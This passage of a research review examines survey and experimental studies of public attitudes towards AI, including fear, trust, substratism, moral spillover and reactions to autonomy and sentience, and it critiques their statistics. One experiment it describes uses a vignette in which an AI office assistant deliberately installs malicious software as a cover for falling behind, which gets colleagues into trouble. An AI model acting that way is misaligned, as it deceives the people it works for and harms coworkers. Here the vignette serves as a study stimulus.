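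With everything else held constant, people one standard deviation higher in perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for a slowdown (about three-quarters of a point on a seven-point scale) and 0.59 higher on support for bans (about one point). People who trusted AI more supported both less. Trust in companies predicted less support for a slowdown but did not significantly predict support for bans once the model included risk.

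People who trusted governments more were less likely to support a slowdown (a correlation of −0.28), but they also tended to trust AI companies and AI. The paper's abstract states that people with more trust in government favour regulation. This was true only among people with similar trust in AI companies and AI, and their support was only somewhat higher. Raising trust in government could therefore fail to build support for regulation if trust in the companies rose with it.

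Some of the link between fear of AI and support for slowdowns and bans may come from how the survey asked about them. Most questions on both were statements to agree or disagree with, so people who tend to agree with any statement would strengthen the link. The slowdown index includes the reversed question, which partly offsets this effect. The ban index has no reversed question, and its link with fear is stronger. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring everything in one survey can bias the results, that they did not preregister their hypotheses, and that the data can't establish causes.

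### How others use the figures

The Sentience Institute's press release on the 2023 results emphasized alarm. It combined figures from different surveys without always identifying their source. It reported 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, a figure from the supplement, although the main wave had found 61.5% with the same wording. It also listed support for banning sentience-related technologies among the significant increases since 2021, whereas the 2023 report describes that increase as a raw change that might not last.

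IT Brief New Zealand's *Concern over AI increasing since emergence of ChatGPT* reprinted much of the release almost word for word, possibly without checking it. The article's breakdown of whether people trust AI's creators to keep control (27% yes, 27% not sure, 26% no) adds up to only 80%, so the "no" figure should probably be 46%.

In a post on policy, the Sentience Institute also used the survey results to advise AI safety advocates that they could expect to be "relatively successful with strong proposals for risk mitigation". Some campaigners have since become more doubtful about emphasising existential risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about it have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction to their own lives. This is consistent with people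 agreeing that AI may end humanity but voting on other issues.

### Newer polls

More recent surveys support the general picture but not the most dramatic numbers. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence*, which reports on a repeated survey called Pulse, found more worry about AI in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023. Fathom (2025), an AI governance group, found that 35% of Americans trusted the federal government to govern AI well and 50% trusted technology companies. In the AIMS supplement, respondents also trusted governments less than companies, and less than any other part of the AI system, even though most wanted governments to regulate it.

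The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and published the results in July 2026. It found that 48.6% considered AI very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% considered it that risky for the average American. Those shares are well below the three-quarters who said in the 2023 AIMS survey that AIs may harm future generations, but "very risky" is a much stronger claim than "may be harmful", so the gap doesn't mean that fear has fallen.

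## Why do some people give AIs moral consideration and others not?

Fear of AI is a weak predictor of how much moral consideration someone gives AIs, and beliefs about machines are a better one. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) found that science fiction fans, people with positive feelings about AIs and people with techno-animist beliefs (that technological objects can have a spirit) gave AIs more moral consideration. People who scored high on substratism, or prejudice against non-biological beings, gave AIs less.

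The study surveyed 300 Americans and analysed 283 of them, after excluding 17 who failed an attention check. They came from Prolific, whose users later turned out to be less sympathetic to AIs than the main AIMS sample. Pauketat and Anthis measured 16 traits and attitudes and used hierarchical regression, which adds predictors in groups, in an order that the researchers fix beforehand. At each step it measures how much more of the variation in people's answers the new group explains. These are the results for three of the outcomes:

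| Group of predictors, in order | Fairness towards AIs | Minds of future AIs | Breadth of moral circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Outlook (planning ahead, abstract thinking) | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Social (preference for hierarchy, science fiction fandom) | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| Expansive (techno-animism, anthropomorphism, global citizenship, openness, norms about valuing humans) | 21% | 12% | 5% |
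| Technological (substratism, sense of connection to AIs, threat, liking for technology) | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| Emotions felt towards AIs | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| All together (rounded separately) | 70% | 44% | 17% |

The totals are a little too high, because a model with 30 variables will fit 283 people partly by chance. The standard adjustment lowers them to 66%, 37% and 7%.

A rise of one standard deviation in substratism was associated with a fall of 0.48 standard deviations on the fairness measure. The same rise in techno-animism was associated with an increase of 0.38, in science fiction fandom with 0.36, and in positive emotions with 0.29. Pauketat and Anthis added the predictors to the model in steps and give each figure from the step at which its predictor entered. The 0.36 for fandom therefore doesn't account for techno-animism, substratism or emotions, which they added later. If science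 fiction fans are more likely to think that machines can have a spirit, some of the 0.36 is due to techno-animism.

### Is substratism a cause or a restatement?

Substratism is the strongest predictor, but also the hardest to interpret. One of the items measuring it is "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans", and one of the fairness items is "considerations of fairness apply to artificial beings too". Anyone who agrees with the first will probably disagree with the second, so the high coefficient partly reflects overlap between the items.

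The substratism statement doesn't mention what AIs are made of, either. Someone might agree with it because they think AIs can't feel anything, rather than because they're prejudiced against silicon. To isolate the prejudice, researchers would have to keep the mind the same and change only the material.

Ladak, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) come closer to doing this in *Substratism*, which reports five preregistered studies. They write that people show little concern for AIs even when the AIs are described as indistinguishable from humans. According to a social media summary quoted in *Word: substratism*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, participants who had to choose would rather protect a single biological human than about 1,000 digital ones. They chose the same way between a real pig and 1,000 digital pigs, so they weren't just siding with their own species. People higher in substratism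 gave less money to a charity for sentient AIs.

A participant who doubts that a digital pig could feel anything would save the real pig even if they had no prejudice against silicon, so the choice measures substratism only in people who accept that the digital pig has the same mind as the real one.

The summary also reports little or no relationship between substratism and racism or sexism. This fits the 2022 data, in which substratism correlated only weakly (0.16) with social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to dominate others. Earlier research found a stronger link between that preference and speciesism.

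### Several kinds of moral consideration

Pauketat and Anthis also asked whether moral consideration is one thing or several. They used factor analysis, which looks for questions that people answer in similar ways, and found six clusters. They then used their own judgement to group these into three dimensions: seeing minds in AIs, having a broad moral circle, and supporting practical measures such as fair treatment and rights.

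The practical measures were strongly correlated with one another, at about 0.8. Having a broad moral circle in general was much more weakly correlated with fairness towards AIs, at only 0.26, so someone who cares about refugees and chimpanzees may not care about robots. The factor analysis grouped robots and AIs with apple trees.

People also judged future AIs more generously than current ones. The average mind perception score was 36 out of 100 for AIs that existed in 2021 and 55 for future AIs. The difference was mostly in perceived emotions, as people rated the two groups' thinking abilities similarly. When asked whether AIs' feelings are worth the same as human feelings, people averaged 1.9 out of 7 for current AIs and 3.2 for future ones. This is a problem for the AIMS survey because its broad definition of "robots/AIs" includes future machines. A respondent who pictures a future android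 may sound more sympathetic than one who pictures a chatbot, even if they have the same values.

Threat predicted very little in this study, as in AIMS. The researchers measured realistic threat (to jobs, for example) and identity threat (to what it means to be human). Identity threat had a curved relationship with four of the outcomes, but answers to the three questions that measured it were not very consistent with each other. Their reliability was 0.50, and researchers usually want at least 0.7.

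The study measured behaviour only by letting participants donate some of a $2 bonus. They gave 29 cents on average, mostly to Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund. The best predictor of the amount was a diet that restricts animal products, while willingness to campaign for AI rights did not correlate significantly with it. None of the five charities was devoted to AIs, so the donations are better evidence of concern for animals than of concern for AIs.

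### Imagining a world with sentient AIs

Pauketat later turned from how people judge AIs to what they expect to happen to them. In *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, Pauketat and colleagues define "world-making" as the production of the future through psychology, culture, design, engineering, policy and social interaction. They analysed the 2,401 respondents to the first two main waves of AIMS, who had imagined a future in which sentient AIs are widespread and rated six statements about it from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"):

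| In this future world | Average rating | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| People use AIs as research subjects | 3.43 | 15% |
| People exploit AIs for their labour | 3.25 | 12% |
| It is important to reduce the share of unhappy AIs | 3.05 | 27% |
| AI welfare is an important social issue | 2.94 | 35% |
| Advocacy for AI rights is necessary | 2.93 | 40% |
| People treat AIs cruelly | 2.79 | 22% |

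Of the six statements the researchers call "forecasts", those on research, labour and cruelty are predictions about what people will do. The statements that advocacy is "necessary" and that reducing unhappiness is "important" are at least partly value judgements. The model explains 12–22% of the variation in answers to the predictions and 27–40% in answers to the rest, so it is better at explaining who thinks AIs ought to matter than what people expect to happen.

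Mind perception, anthropomorphism and liberal politics predicted higher ratings on all six statements, and techno-animism did on five. Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in things that aren't human, was a weak predictor in the 2022 study, where it predicted only mind perception and the value of feelings for current AIs. But that study's scale also included questions about things other than machines, such as whether a cheetah experiences emotions. The four questions in the AIMS version are all about machines, including whether the average robot has consciousness. They nearly repeat the mind perception questions, and the two measures correlate at 0.68.

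Pauketat and colleagues suggest that the same people expected both more cruelty to AIs and more need for advocacy because people who see minds in AIs also see how badly things could go for them. This makes sense, since an AI would have to be able to feel for anyone to be cruel to it.

But the way people use sliders could produce the same pattern. Respondents used sliders to answer all six statements and the questions on mind perception, anthropomorphism and techno-animism. Someone who tends to push sliders to the right will score high on all of these measures. Perceived threat, which the survey measured with ordinary answer options, had almost no correlation with expecting cruelty or exploitation.

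The paper's data can't support its larger claim that people's expectations help shape the future. Pauketat and colleagues say they didn't study world-making actions, such as campaigning or passing laws. They cite experiments from other fields, including one in which positive visions of a green future made people more willing to act on climate change. That experiment makes the idea plausible, but it measured intentions, and nobody has shown the same effect for sentient AI. Someone who expects people to exploit AIs could campaign against it, join in or do nothing.

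### Does one bad AI lower opinion of all AIs?

Both of these studies are surveys, so their results are correlations. Pauketat and her colleagues have also run experiments to test causes, randomly assigning people to read different descriptions of an AI.

The first experiments were about "moral spillover", the transfer of a moral attitude from one being or group to another. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023) reviewed earlier evidence for it. In one study, children aged five and seven who had a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did. Spillover can also be negative, as when people hold a criminal's relatives responsible for the crime. Manoli and Pauketat worried that bad feeling towards one AI could spread to all of them and keep sentient AIs out of the moral circle.

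In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) ran two preregistered experiments. In the first, 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software onto company equipment as an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software for its work. Participants then rated the assistant, and chatbot or human assistants in general, on how likely they were to act immorally and how much moral consideration they deserved.

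When one assistant behaved badly, people's opinion of the whole group fell, about as much for human assistants as for chatbots. On a seven-point scale, moral consideration fell from 3.82 to 3.45 for chatbot assistants and from 5.89 to 5.53 for human assistants.

The second experiment, with 684 people, made three changes. The assistant now had a name, Ezal. Participants rated "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general" instead of assistants, and everyone rated both groups. The story was otherwise the same:

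| Rating of the assistant's group (1–7) | After neutral act | After immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| AIs: likely to act immorally | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans: likely to act immorally | 4.05 | 4.15 |
| AIs: deserve moral consideration | 4.28 | 3.65 |
| Humans: deserve moral consideration | 6.59 | 6.34 |

Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge all AIs for the actions of one but don't do the same to humans. On expected immorality, the contrast is clear. On moral consideration, it is probably a difference of degree. The paper reports the fall for humans as non-significant (p = 0.47), but from the printed averages and standard errors it comes to

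(6.59 − 6.34) / √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 3.5

standard errors, which is hard to dismiss as chance. The paper's test probably assumes that answers are equally spread out in every condition. People disagreed much more about AIs than about humans, so that assumption would make a small change in views of humans harder to detect. The fall for AIs was still larger, by about 2.3 standard errors.

The term "double standard" also makes the ratings sound worse for AIs than they were. Even after reading about a bad AI, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans to act immorally, but their view of AIs changed more than their view of humans did. The larger change may be reasonable, since people already know many humans, and different AI products can run on the same underlying model. Because the researchers made three changes at once, the experiments can't show which one stopped the spillover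 to humans.

Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 182 of the 866 people they recruited for the second experiment, many because they couldn't correctly say whether Ezal was a human or an AI. The remaining participants may have been unusually attentive.

Both experiments used written stories and measured reactions immediately afterwards. Pauketat says the institute's current work includes a project on spillover from interactions with robots in Japan, which could test whether the effect also occurs with real machines. Japan is an interesting place to test this because scholars have traced techno-animism there partly to Shinto beliefs. No results appear to be public as of December 2026.

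### Autonomy and sentience

People often imagine advanced AIs as both independent and able to feel, so it is hard to tell which quality they are reacting to. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in four preregistered experiments with 2,702 people from Prolific. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant". An autonomous Corion could turn itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and it stopped its calculations to read about wind. A sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. The other versions of Corion were explicitly described as lacking these abilities.

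The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied the two together, so Corion had both, one or neither. The fourth also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case they clashed with people's own ideas. Participants then answered questions about Corion's mind and about the treatment and dangers of AIs in general.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). For the last two experiments, they are approximations from the published F statistics, using *d* ≈ 2√(F / degrees of freedom).

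| Experiment | People | Autonomy: moral treatment | Sentience: moral treatment | Autonomy: perceived threat | Sentience: perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | 0.44 | not tested | 0.28 | not tested |
| 2 | 256 | not tested | 0.24 (p = 0.054) | not tested | 0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.24 | not significant |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 | not significant |

Sentience and autonomy both increased moral consideration. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience increased it more, but the evidence for that is weak. Weighted by sample size, the average effect on moral treatment is about 0.31 for sentience and 0.26 for autonomy, a gap of roughly one standard error. The paper's meta-analysis finds a clearly larger overall effect for sentience (0.90 against 0.70), but it combines seven outcomes, including how much mind people saw in Corion, where sentience had a far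 larger effect.

In the fourth experiment, people who read about a Corion with both qualities gave AIs no more moral consideration than people who read about a Corion with one. Those who read about a Corion with neither gave AIs less. Every group was told what Corion could or couldn't do, so the results have two possible explanations. Describing an AI as sentient may make people more sympathetic to AIs, or describing one as lacking both qualities may make them less so.

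Autonomy increased perceived threat more consistently than sentience did, though its effect was small in the largest experiment. Sentience increased perceived threat only in the second experiment, where participants had read nothing about autonomy. They rated the sentient Corion as much more autonomous than the non-sentient one, so they may have been reacting to the autonomy they assumed it had. When the descriptions specified autonomy separately, sentience no longer made AIs seem more threatening.

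In these experiments, autonomy increased both fear of AI and moral concern for it, which complicates the team's worry that the two compete. Making an AI seem more threatening doesn't necessarily make people care less about how others treat it. But the experiments didn't test the effect of reading warnings about AI, so they don't rule out a trade-off.

Autonomy never changed support for bans on sentience-related technologies. Sentience raised support in the second experiment, lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth.
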